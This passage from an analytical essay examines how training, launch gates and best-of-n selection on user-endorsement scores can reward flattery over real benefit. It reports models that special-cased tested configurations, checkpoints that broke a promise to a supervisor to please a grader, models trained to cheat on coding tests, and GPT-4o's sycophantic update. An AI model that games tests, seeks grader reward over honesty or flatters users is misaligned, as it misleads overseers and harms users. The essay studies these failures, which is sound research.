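The effects of small decisions add up. Suppose the team tries 100 changes over a few years. Each shifts benefit and bias by independent random amounts, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.4 points. Comparing two groups of 400 users adds a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so the team often keeps a bad change or rejects a good one. The measured difference has a variance of 0.36 + 0.16 + 2, so its standard deviation is 1.59. If the changes are Gaussian, a kept change raises benefit on average by 0.8 × 0.36/1.59, or 0.18 points, and bias by 0.8 × 0.16/1.59,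 or 0.08 points.

If the effects add, the roughly 50 changes the team keeps will raise endorsement by 13 points, 9 from benefit and 4 from bias, compared with about 11 points, leaving out sampling error, from releasing the best of 1,000 finished versions in the earlier example. So a team can select for endorsement as strongly as a very strict launch gate would, through a series of tests that are each too noisy to look like optimization.

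Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, ran a keep-if-better loop of this kind in which three language models tried to speed up programs for Apple graphics chips. In each round, a model proposed a revision, and a script kept it only if it scored better than the current program on a set of test configurations. The models' weights never changed. After the search, Gallego measured the final program on a configuration the search had not used.

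Of 53 programs that had gained at least 5% on the tests, 37 also improved on the new configuration. Of the 16 that did not, two ran on hardware that left no room for improvement. Most of the others depended on details of the tests, though nobody had asked the models to game them. One program scored eight times as high as the original on the tested configurations but 10% lower on the new one, because the model had written fast code for the tested case and left slow code for everything else.

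Changing a system prompt can raise a metric without improving the product. A product team would probably see this less often than with a program that can check which test it is running, because a prompt gives less exact control. Wahi describes a production system in which one revised prompt raised an automated judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

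A company that surveys new people each quarter avoids the score inflation that comes from reusing test cases. Gallego proves that when a loop reuses the same N test cases, the score can inflate by an amount proportional to √(k/N), where k is the number of yes-or-no results the loop has fed back. Quadrupling k therefore doubles the possible inflation. This inflation comes from quirks of the particular test cases, which a fresh sample of users doesn't share. But new users are just as susceptible to flattery, so the 4 points of bias in the example would remain.

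Knowing what a measure covers can be enough to distort it. The instructions for three of Gallego's tasks mistakenly described the configuration he was holding back. Four winning programs contained special code for that configuration, though it had never affected their scores during the search. When he removed the descriptions and ran the searches again, all four shortcuts disappeared. An engineer who has read the endorsement questionnaire could similarly tailor an assistant to it, and so could a language model that drafts new prompts with the questionnaire in view.

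### Training on a close relative

Even if a company never uses endorsement to make decisions, training the assistant on a similar measure can still distort endorsement. Assistants learn largely from people's immediate preferences, and anything that makes a response more appealing without helping the user may also raise endorsement. For example, a warm, confident tone could get a thumbs-up right away and also lead the user to remember the conversation fondly three months later.

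To see how much this matters, suppose the trained score is T = B + t and the watched endorsement score is S = B + b, where B is benefit, t and b are the biases in the two scores, and sampling error is ignored. Suppose also that B, t and b are jointly Gaussian with standard deviations of 3, 4 and 2, and that neither bias is related to benefit. Treat training as a choice among possible assistants that raises T by 10 points. By the reasoning that gave the share k earlier, benefit rises by 10 × Var(B)/Var(T) = 10 × 9/25 = 3.6 points. The bias in endorsement rises by 10 × Cov(b, t)/Var(T) = 10 × 8ρ/25 = 3.2ρ points, where ρ is the correlation between the two biases.

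| Correlation between the biases | Rise in benefit | Rise in endorsement | Share of that rise that is benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 69% |
| 0.75 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 60% |

With no correlation, endorsement is an excellent check. It rises by 3.6 points while the trained score rises by 10, so the company can see that most of the gain in the trained score was not real benefit. At a correlation of 0.5, real benefit makes up 69% of the rise in endorsement, the same share the company would get by choosing versions on endorsement directly. At 0.75, endorsement is a worse guide than it would be if the company selected on it. If training continues past its peak, so that benefit falls by 1 point while the shared bias adds 2.4, the dashboard will still show an improvement of 1.4 points.

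Nobody has measured this correlation for endorsement, and it probably differs by type of harm. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users who regretted a message gave low ratings after seeing the result, so a later survey could expose an assistant that had learned to write messages people like at first. Users with false beliefs kept giving high ratings, so an immediate rating and a later one would both miss the harm.

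A company's training signal may also be less biased than raw thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers made little difference to how often the chosen answer took over the user's judgement. The reward model therefore neither strongly favoured such answers, as users did, nor corrected for that preference, at least on artificial prompts and with a grader they describe as noisy.

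Past agreement between thumbs-up and endorsement scores is weak reassurance. In three searches that Gallego traced round by round, the tested and untested scores moved together until the program began to treat the tested cases specially. After that, the tested score kept rising, while either the untested score fell below its starting point or the program gave wrong results. The untested score revealed the problem because the shortcut didn't raise it. Comparing thumbs-up with endorsement won't reveal a shortcut that raises both.

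### Pursuing a score that was never a reward

People or training algorithms can select for a high score, but a capable model might also aim for one itself, if it knew about the score and had learned to care about how others judge it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Their definition of a grader includes a monitor that watches a model in use, so in principle it covers a dashboard.

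The tendency is hard to detect, because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader act alike whenever the two want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave models false beliefs that set them at odds. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbook passages. For one copy, the documents described an automated grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers explicit loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is the difference between the copies:

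gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader favours them) − (rate when the grader opposes them)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how a model behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The documents had to describe both parties because, in early trials with documents about only one, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

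The team applied the method to four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

A further test replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leadership that wanted honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When they described a grader that rewarded honesty and leadership that wanted finished tasks, it did so 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87%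 rate before it saw any documents, so most of the difference between its two rates came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

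The documents changed behaviour without any reward for the new preference, so leaving the endorsement survey out of the reward doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore it. A model could learn about the survey from its maker's public statements or from a stray note in a conversation. In one example that the researchers picked by hand, a user asked for a random odd number, a block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewards even ones, and a late checkpoint answered 4.

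The study doesn't show that models pursue survey scores. Its invented grader hands out rewards, unlike a dashboard. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, most of them short, and their evidence of growth over training comes from a single run. The models also tended to follow the grader's preferences over those of the users in the documents, so a model like this would probably try to raise its survey scores only if it predicted that the answers would affect its reward. It would also have to infer what makes people endorse their reliance three months later, which is much harder than inferring which style of loop to write.

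Models with other motives might try to raise a metric even if it is only monitored. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes hypothetical models that want developers to deploy them, even if that means getting less reward. Such a model would have reason to raise any metric its developer checks before a launch, including one never used in training. No experiment backs this argument about which motives training could favour, and Redwood Research considers it far from certain that such motives will arise.

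### When watching adds almost no pressure

Monitoring endorsement adds almost no selection pressure if a company uses the score only as an alarm. A large drop prompts staff to investigate, and they choose a remedy based on other evidence, such as interviews with users. A quarterly alarm gives staff at most four yes-or-no results a year, whereas the team in the earlier example received 100. But if staff try one remedy after another until the score recovers, they are selecting by endorsement again.

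The training signals also must not share the survey's weaknesses. Endorsement is a good check on an assistant rewarded for code that passes tests, because flattery doesn't make code run, but a poorer check on one trained on thumbs-up ratings, which flattery can raise. The assistant should also have little reason to think that the survey affects its reward or release, which is easiest to arrange when the survey really affects neither.

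Companies that start by using endorsement only to monitor their assistants are likely to drift into optimizing for it. Engineers who can see the endorsement chart will prefer changes that raised it, and few will record that this was the reason. Fresh respondents and a well-written questionnaire can't prevent this, so companies need separate procedures to protect the measure.

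## Using endorsement to decide which model to launch

Using endorsement as a launch gate can produce a quite different model from training on endorsement, even if both models score well, because the gate only accepts or rejects finished candidates.

### Why a test can work better than a training signal

A candidate counts as good if its users benefit more than users of the current version do. Suppose that one in ten of the company's training ideas produces a good candidate, and that the endorsement test passes 90% of good candidates and fails 90% of bad ones. Out of 100 candidates, 9 of the 10 good ones pass, along with 9 of the 90 bad ones. If the company tries its ideas in random order and releases the first candidate to pass, that candidate has a 50% chance of being good.

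Suppose the company trains on the test instead. Many bad candidates may need only a small change to pass. For example, an assistant that leads people into poor decisions could end each conversation by praising how carefully they had thought things through. Training would probably produce this praise long before it improved the decisions. If every bad candidate can pass with a change like this, the test no longer separates good candidates from bad ones, and the chance of releasing a good model is back to 10%.

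The gate does better because it never changes a candidate. Some bad candidates will pass by chance, but the hundredth bad candidate is no more likely to pass than the first. The 50% figure follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, while the 10% figure is only a guess about what training would produce.

An endorsement survey could plausibly be this informative. In the earlier example, benefit, bias and sampling error had standard deviations of 3, 2 and 1 points. A version that scores in the top tenth on the survey then has about a 56% chance of being in the top tenth for benefit.

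### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats candidates as independent draws, but one company's candidates share staff, data and most of their training. Perhaps there is an even chance that the company's approach is sound, in which case 20% of its candidates are good, and otherwise none are. On average, 10% of candidates are still good, and one that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being good. But a candidate that passes after five others have failed has only a 34% chance, because the failures suggest that the approach is unsound. A company that keeps testing candidates until one passes will release a good model about 35% of the time.

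The company must also release the first candidate that clears a fixed bar, rather than the highest scorer. This matters most when a rare candidate has an enormous bias. In the earlier example, where one version in a thousand has a charming manner, releasing the top scorer of 1,000 versions gave an expected benefit of 3.3 points above average. Releasing the first version to score at least 65 would give 4.3 points. Only about 1% of the versions that clear that bar are charming, and the company would need to test about 11 versions to find one that clears it.

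Finally, the calculation assumes that the company learns nothing from earlier scores. In practice, if three candidates with a warm tone pass and three with a dry tone fail, the next candidate will be warm. The company is then searching for whatever raises endorsement, as a training algorithm does, though in far fewer steps. Ignoring the scores would discard evidence about which training ideas tend to produce bad models. It would also be slow, because blind redrawing takes between five and six candidates on average, or well over a year of three-month surveys run one after another.

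Even where these assumptions hold, the comparison is unfair to training, because it assumes that training on endorsement never makes good candidates more common. Bayes' rule allows for both effects:

odds that a passing candidate is good = odds before the test × (share of good candidates that pass ÷ share of bad candidates that pass)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how informative a pass is. If one candidate in ten is good, the odds that a candidate is good are 1 to 9 before the test. With a likelihood ratio of 9, a pass makes those odds even. Training on endorsement can change both the odds and the ratio, as these invented cases illustrate.

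| Case | Good candidates before the test | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing candidate is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate only | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Training finds a shortcut | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Training helps, and weakens the test | 40% | 2 | 57% |
| Training helps a lot, and ruins the test | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| Bad candidates pass more often than good ones | 10% | 0.5 | 5% |

Training is the better policy if it raises the odds of a good candidate by a larger factor than it lowers the likelihood ratio. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward rose and then fell, so the better choice may depend on how long the company trains. Another drawback of training is that, even if 60% of the company's candidates are now good, the company can't use a ruined test to tell whether the one it is about to release is among them.

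The last row of the table is the most worrying for a launch gate, because if flattering candidates pass more often than useful ones, the company would do better to choose at random. This can happen even if the company never trains on endorsement, for instance if it trains on another signal with a similar bias.

### Luck in the winning score

Most companies will want to release the best of several candidate models, and part of the winner's lead will usually be luck. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

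In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates the top score on public leaderboards of language models. For SWE-bench Verified, which had scores for 173 models on 500 software engineering tasks, they repeatedly ranked the models on a smaller random set of tasks and recorded how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on all 500. They then scaled the average difference down to allow for the smaller set. The two models tied for first place had solved 79.2% of the tasks, and by this estimate 0.9 percentage points of that was luck. In 2025 the top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated luck in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

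The winner's curse grows when a developer keeps choosing winners on the same test. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small language models rewrite their own instructions four times per round. As in Gallego's loop, a rewrite was kept only if it scored better, and every round used the same test questions. After the first round, between 4% and 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

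Hu and Tang also derive how large a measured gain should be before a developer accepts a change. Let μ be the average true effect of a candidate, s the standard deviation of those effects, and e the standard deviation of the measurement error. If all of these follow bell curves and the errors are independent, the best bar for a single decision is

measured gain > −μ·e²/s²

Suppose candidates are on average 1 point worse than the current version, as most changes to a working product may be, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. Comparing two groups of 400 respondents gives an error variance of 2, so the company should release a candidate only if it scores at least 2 points higher than the current version. If the candidates also differ in bias, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the required lead rises to 3 points because the bias adds noise to the comparison. This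 rule applies to one launch at a time. Hu and Tang tried stricter acceptance rules over whole runs that reused the same questions, and none did better than keeping whatever scored higher.

Online businesses have the same problem with A/B tests. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) notes that selecting experiments by their measured effects leads companies to declare ineffective changes winners, and that repeating the experiments on a large scale would be prohibitively expensive. It proposes combining each result with prior assumptions about how large such effects usually are. This can correct for luck, but not for flattery if the assumptions come from earlier scores that flattery also raised.

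### Many private candidates, one public score

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, shows what can happen when companies use human judgements to choose among many candidate models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site estimates a strength π for each model so that model i beats model j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j), and converts the strengths into scores. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

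Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many variants privately and published only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 such variants from Meta, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. According to the paper's conference version, the company with 27 private variants then made one model public, which took second place.

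To find out how much this could help, Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, entered some models of their own. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated testing more variants, but the paper gives inconsistent results. The gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

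LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that any company could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error. It also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. In its own simulation, choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes raised the score by only about 11 points, enough to win 51.6% of votes instead of 50%. Even this advantage would disappear as new votes came in after release.

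The operator is probably right about luck. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates luck from real differences between variants, and argues that real differences are fine because a benchmark should help companies find their best model. That argument holds only if "best" means the model that wins the most votes. If one variant wins votes by being more useful and another by being more flattering, both advantages are real differences and will remain however many new votes are collected.

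Singh and colleagues have some evidence that a model can improve at winning such contests without improving more generally. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a standard competitor. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena objected that a language model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. A knowledge test is also poor at detecting better conversation, and some of the improvement on ArenaHard may have been valuable to users.

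Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies may still test several variants privately, but the site now guards against lucky scores by marking a released model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. A company that uses endorsement to decide which model to launch could do the same by surveying new users of the chosen model after launch. If the score drops, the difference is probably due to luck. Even if it doesn't drop, the company still won't know how much of the score is due to bias.

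### Ten launches in a row

Bias matters more when a company repeats the choice, because each new model starts from the last winner. Suppose a company has eight candidates for every launch, and their benefit and bias each have a standard deviation of 1 point. With about 6,400 respondents per candidate, the sampling error is 0.25 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 + 0.0625), or 1.44 points. The highest of eight draws from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score should be 2.04 points above the average candidate's.

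Each component contributes to this lead in proportion to its variance. Benefit accounts for 1/2.0625 of the lead, or 0.99 points. Bias accounts for another 0.99 points, and luck for 0.06.

For the next launch, the company builds eight new candidates from the winner. They vary around it as much as the first eight varied around their average. If the effects add up, benefit and bias each rise by 5.0 points after five launches and by 9.9 after ten. A typical score of 60 would then be about 80 after ten launches, but only half of the increase would be benefit to users. The table gives the totals after ten launches for surveys of different sizes.

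| Respondents per candidate | Sum of the ten winning leads | From benefit | From bias | From luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 24.7 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 6,400 | 20.4 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.6 |
| Every user | 20.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0 |

Larger surveys nearly eliminate luck, but they slightly increase the bias that builds up, because greater precision improves the odds of finding the most flattering candidate as much as the most useful one.

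In this example the gate still works well for users, who gain almost 10 points of benefit. The result is worse if real improvements become harder to find while flattery stays easy. If the standard deviation of benefit falls to 0.5 points after the fifth launch, the last five launches add 1.6 points of benefit and 6.2 points of bias. Whether users end up worse off depends on the source of the bias. A pleasant tone does them little harm, but an assistant that has learned to agree with bad plans could do enough harm to outweigh the 1.6 points of benefit.

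The totals could also be too high, because the effects may not keep adding up. People may enjoy a little flattery but find a lot of it irritating, in which case the company would eventually see the problem in the endorsement score. OpenAI experienced something like this in April 2025, but only after the launch.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, which in April 2025 was the default model in ChatGPT, a product with 500 million weekly users. Reinforcement learning combined several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

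*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose among many versions of the update. It first picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then gave those to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success at the company.

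OpenAI also asked experienced staff to try each new model, which it called a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. According to OpenAI, its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

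None of OpenAI's launch checks measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update solely because of its testers' impressions. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT kept giving them unearned praise. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI, the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

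That previous version, called GG, was also rather sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made the model too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. So OpenAI had probably already released at least one version that combined real improvements with more flattery, and users still had both after the company went back to GG.

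### What went wrong in training, and what went wrong at launch

OpenAI trained the update on users' thumbs ratings, then used thumbs ratings again, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, to decide whether to launch it.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that thumbs ratings had probably made the problem worse. Its first statement, a few days earlier, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that the company traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters describe a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal. The case fits the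 worry about training on user approval, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

The evidence about the launch decision is clearer. Two parts of the company's process gave conflicting results about HH, and the A/B test wrongly favored it. More participants would hardly have helped, because the people in the test really did like the model. The test also wasn't an independent check on the training, because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the training had rewarded.

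The A/B test failed to catch the problem and may have made it worse. OpenAI picked HH from several versions because users preferred it and returned to it more, so if the others were less flattering, the test selected for flattery. But the best of five candidates is typically only about 1.2 standard deviations above their average, so choosing among a handful can't add much flattery unless they already differ a lot. Training can change a model much more, which suggests that it caused most of the problem. The other versions' scores would settle this, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

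The public backlash doesn't show that the average user disliked HH, because the complaints came from the most vocal users and the A/B test suggests that many others were pleased. OpenAI judged the update a failure partly because it broke the company's published rules for model behavior, which discourage sycophancy. A company that relied only on average ratings might have kept the update.

All of these were immediate ratings or records of behaviour. OpenAI had not surveyed anyone about endorsement, and HH was fully available for only a few days. The episode is therefore a strong reason not to let thumbs ratings and return visits decide a launch, but only indirect evidence about endorsement. It gave OpenAI a reason to put more weight on long-term satisfaction, but did not show whether doing so would have led to a better decision.

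Metrics like these can also count against a safer model. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and better at recognising users in distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that a memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

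### Using endorsement as a veto

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests suggest that users like the model. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

A company could similarly use endorsement to block launches but not to choose among the remaining candidates. Suppose it rejects only the lowest-scoring tenth of the earlier pool, in which benefit and bias vary equally, and chooses among the rest on evidence unrelated to the survey. Each launch then adds about 0.14 points of bias, compared with 0.99 if the company launches the highest scorer of eight. Over ten launches, the total would be 1.4 points instead of 9.9.

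However, the survey then also adds only 0.14 points of benefit per launch, so the company needs another way to identify useful candidates. It could test a coding assistant by checking whether the code works, but for a relationship-advice assistant it may have nothing better than the survey, and will be tempted to pick the top scorer anyway.

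## Using predicted endorsement to choose among answers

Best-of-n has to rely on predicted endorsement because the assistant picks a draft within seconds, months before the survey. Users judge only the answers they received, so nobody learns whether they would have been happier with the discarded ones. Sending the draft with the highest predicted endorsement favours drafts that would raise survey scores without helping the user, as well as drafts that the predictor has overrated.

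### Building the predictor

The company starts by collecting survey responses together with the respondents' conversations. The hardest step is to divide each user's single rating among three months of the assistant's answers, perhaps 600 of them. The crudest solution labels all 600 with that rating. A better one trains the predictor to score each answer separately, so that the average of a user's 600 scores comes close to their rating. Once trained, the predictor scores n drafts for every new message, and the assistant sends the highest-scoring one.

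Engagement is much easier to attribute to single answers. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a predictor that Chai Research built for its app, where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In one version, a bot's message counted as engaging if the user replied to it. Chai could label millions of messages this way without asking anyone to rate them.

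An endorsement predictor could look accurate and still be useless for choosing among drafts. People who mainly ask for code may endorse their reliance on the assistant more than people who ask about their relationships, and cheerful people may give higher ratings than gloomy ones. A predictor that had learned only these differences would do well on new surveys. But all the drafts for a message answer the same question from the same person, so it would give them nearly equal scores and choose almost at random. The company needs to know how well the predictor ranks answers to the same prompt, and its surveys don't compare such answers.

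With four thousand surveys, the company can detect only large effects of an assistant's habits. Suppose it wants to know whether users are better off when the assistant gives a verdict or when it helps them weigh the options. The share of answers that give a verdict has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across users, and ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The estimated difference between always and never giving verdicts then has a standard error of 20/(0.1 × √4,000), or 3.2 points. The true difference would have to be about 9 points for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even a detected difference might only reflect the kind of person who asks for verdicts. Randomly assigning users to versions that give more or fewer verdicts would rule out that explanation, and would also shrink the standard error if the versions differed enough.

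### What limits the harm

Best-of-n can choose only from the n drafts, so it raises an answer's probability at most n-fold. If one answer in 1,000 urges the user to cut off their family, best-of-4 can raise that to at most four in 1,000, however highly the predictor scores such answers.

Choosing the best of n answers multiplies any answer's probability by at most n, which limits how much selection can magnify the predictor's errors. Let w be that factor for a given answer, and let ε be the predictor's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers. The average error on chosen answers equals the average, over ordinary answers, of w times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε times the square root of the average of w². Since w is at most n and averages 1, the average of w² is at most n. The average error on chosen answers is therefore at most √n·ε, which is 2ε for best-of-4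 and 10ε for best-of-100.

With a small n, the assistant is also unlikely to send one of the very highest-scoring answers it could write, where the predictor is least reliable. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) express the result of best-of-n as an average over score percentiles, weighted more toward the top as n grows. The chosen answer comes from the top 1% of possible answers 4% of the time with 4 drafts and about half the time with 64.

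Drafting and scoring n answers takes roughly n times as much computation as writing one, so the company has a reason to keep n small.

### A small tilt in every message

These limits apply to a single message, but the assistant chooses again for every message. Suppose a tenth of its drafts contain unearned praise and the predictor always scores those highest. With best-of-4, the assistant sends unearned praise whenever at least one of the four drafts contains it, which happens 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Over 600 messages, the user receives about 206 such answers, compared with 60 if the assistant wrote only one draft per message.

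Random errors mostly cancel out over so many messages, but a consistent bias adds up. Suppose that, across drafts for the same message, benefit has a standard deviation of 1 unit, bias 0.7 and the predictor's random error 2. By the reasoning that gave the share k earlier, the highest-scoring of four drafts scores 2.4 units above average, of which 0.44 is benefit, 0.21 is bias and the rest is random error. After 600 messages, the user has gained about 260 units of benefit, along with 130 of bias. A predictor too noisy to be reliable on any one answer can therefore still noticeably change how an assistant treats someone over three months.

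Earlier choices also influence later drafts, because the assistant writes each draft based on the conversation so far. If it has already praised the user several times, more of its next drafts will probably do so too. The n-fold limit therefore holds for each message given the ones before it, but not for the conversation as a whole. Best-of-4 adds at most 0.64 nats of KL divergence per message, or about 380 nats over 600 messages.

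Chai's results suggest that these effects can be large. Using a predictor trained on 24 million examples to choose among four drafts per message lengthened conversations by 50%. The most successful version lengthened them by up to 70% and raised user retention by more than 30%. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the longer conversations were good for anyone. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) reports much smaller effects from choosing email subject lines by predicted engagement, though a subject line offers far less room for influence than a long conversation. Sessions rose by 1% and weekly active users by 0.4%, and choosing from more than two candidates did not clearly increase the gains.

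### When more drafts make answers worse

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how badly best-of-n can do with an imperfect predictor. The number of drafts has to be large enough to include a good answer. How large depends on coverage, meaning how readily the assistant already produces good answers. If one in ten of its ordinary answers is good, the coverage coefficient C is 10. On a scale where quality runs from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of always giving a good answer by at most

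C/n + ε√n

The first term shrinks as n grows, because the drafts are more likely to include a good one. The second grows, because the selected draft is more likely to be one the predictor overrates. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best n of (2C/ε)^(2/3), so doubling the predictor's error lowers the best n by about 37%. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss grows in proportion to √n, so the second term isn't just an artifact of the proof. But it describes the worst case, and many predictors do better.

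Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, claim that the gold reward inevitably rises and then falls under a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n. Their theorem shows only that, as n grows, the gold reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once, so it could also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

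Even this needs an assumption beyond the theorem's stated conditions. Suppose an answer at score percentile u, from 0 to 1, has a gold reward of u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. This meets those conditions, but the average gold reward under best-of-n is n/(n+1) − n/(n+10) + n/(n+100), which changes direction twice. It rises to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 25, and rises again to 0.58 at n = 100. Gui and colleagues prove a version that holds, in which the best-of-n curve can't change direction more times than the curve relating score percentile to gold reward. So drawing more drafts can lower the average gold reward only if, somewhere in the ranking, answers with higher scores are worse.

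This can happen even if the predictor is right on average. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct draft and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If incorrect answers score lower on average but vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls, because the maximum of many draws depends more on their spread than on their average. For Gaussian scores, the two sides draw level at roughly

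n = exp(a²/(2b²))

where a is the gap between the average scores and b the gap between the standard deviations. If correct answers average 1 point higher and the standard deviation of incorrect ones is 0.5 points larger, this is about 7 drafts. If it is only 0.25 points larger, it is about 3,000. An endorsement predictor could easily have this problem. Sober, useful answers might all score fairly well, while flattering ones might score anywhere from terrible to superb.

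Such failures seem uncommon when answers are easy to check. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, such as mathematics and programming, with up to 32 answers per prompt. Best-of-n clearly did harm in only 4 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming. In one of these, accuracy peaked at n = 2. In the other three, one of which used a reward model with 340 billion parameters, picking an answer at random would have been better. An endorsement predictor would be trained on far less data than these models were, and nobody could check its choices against a correct answer.

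### Which remedies would carry over

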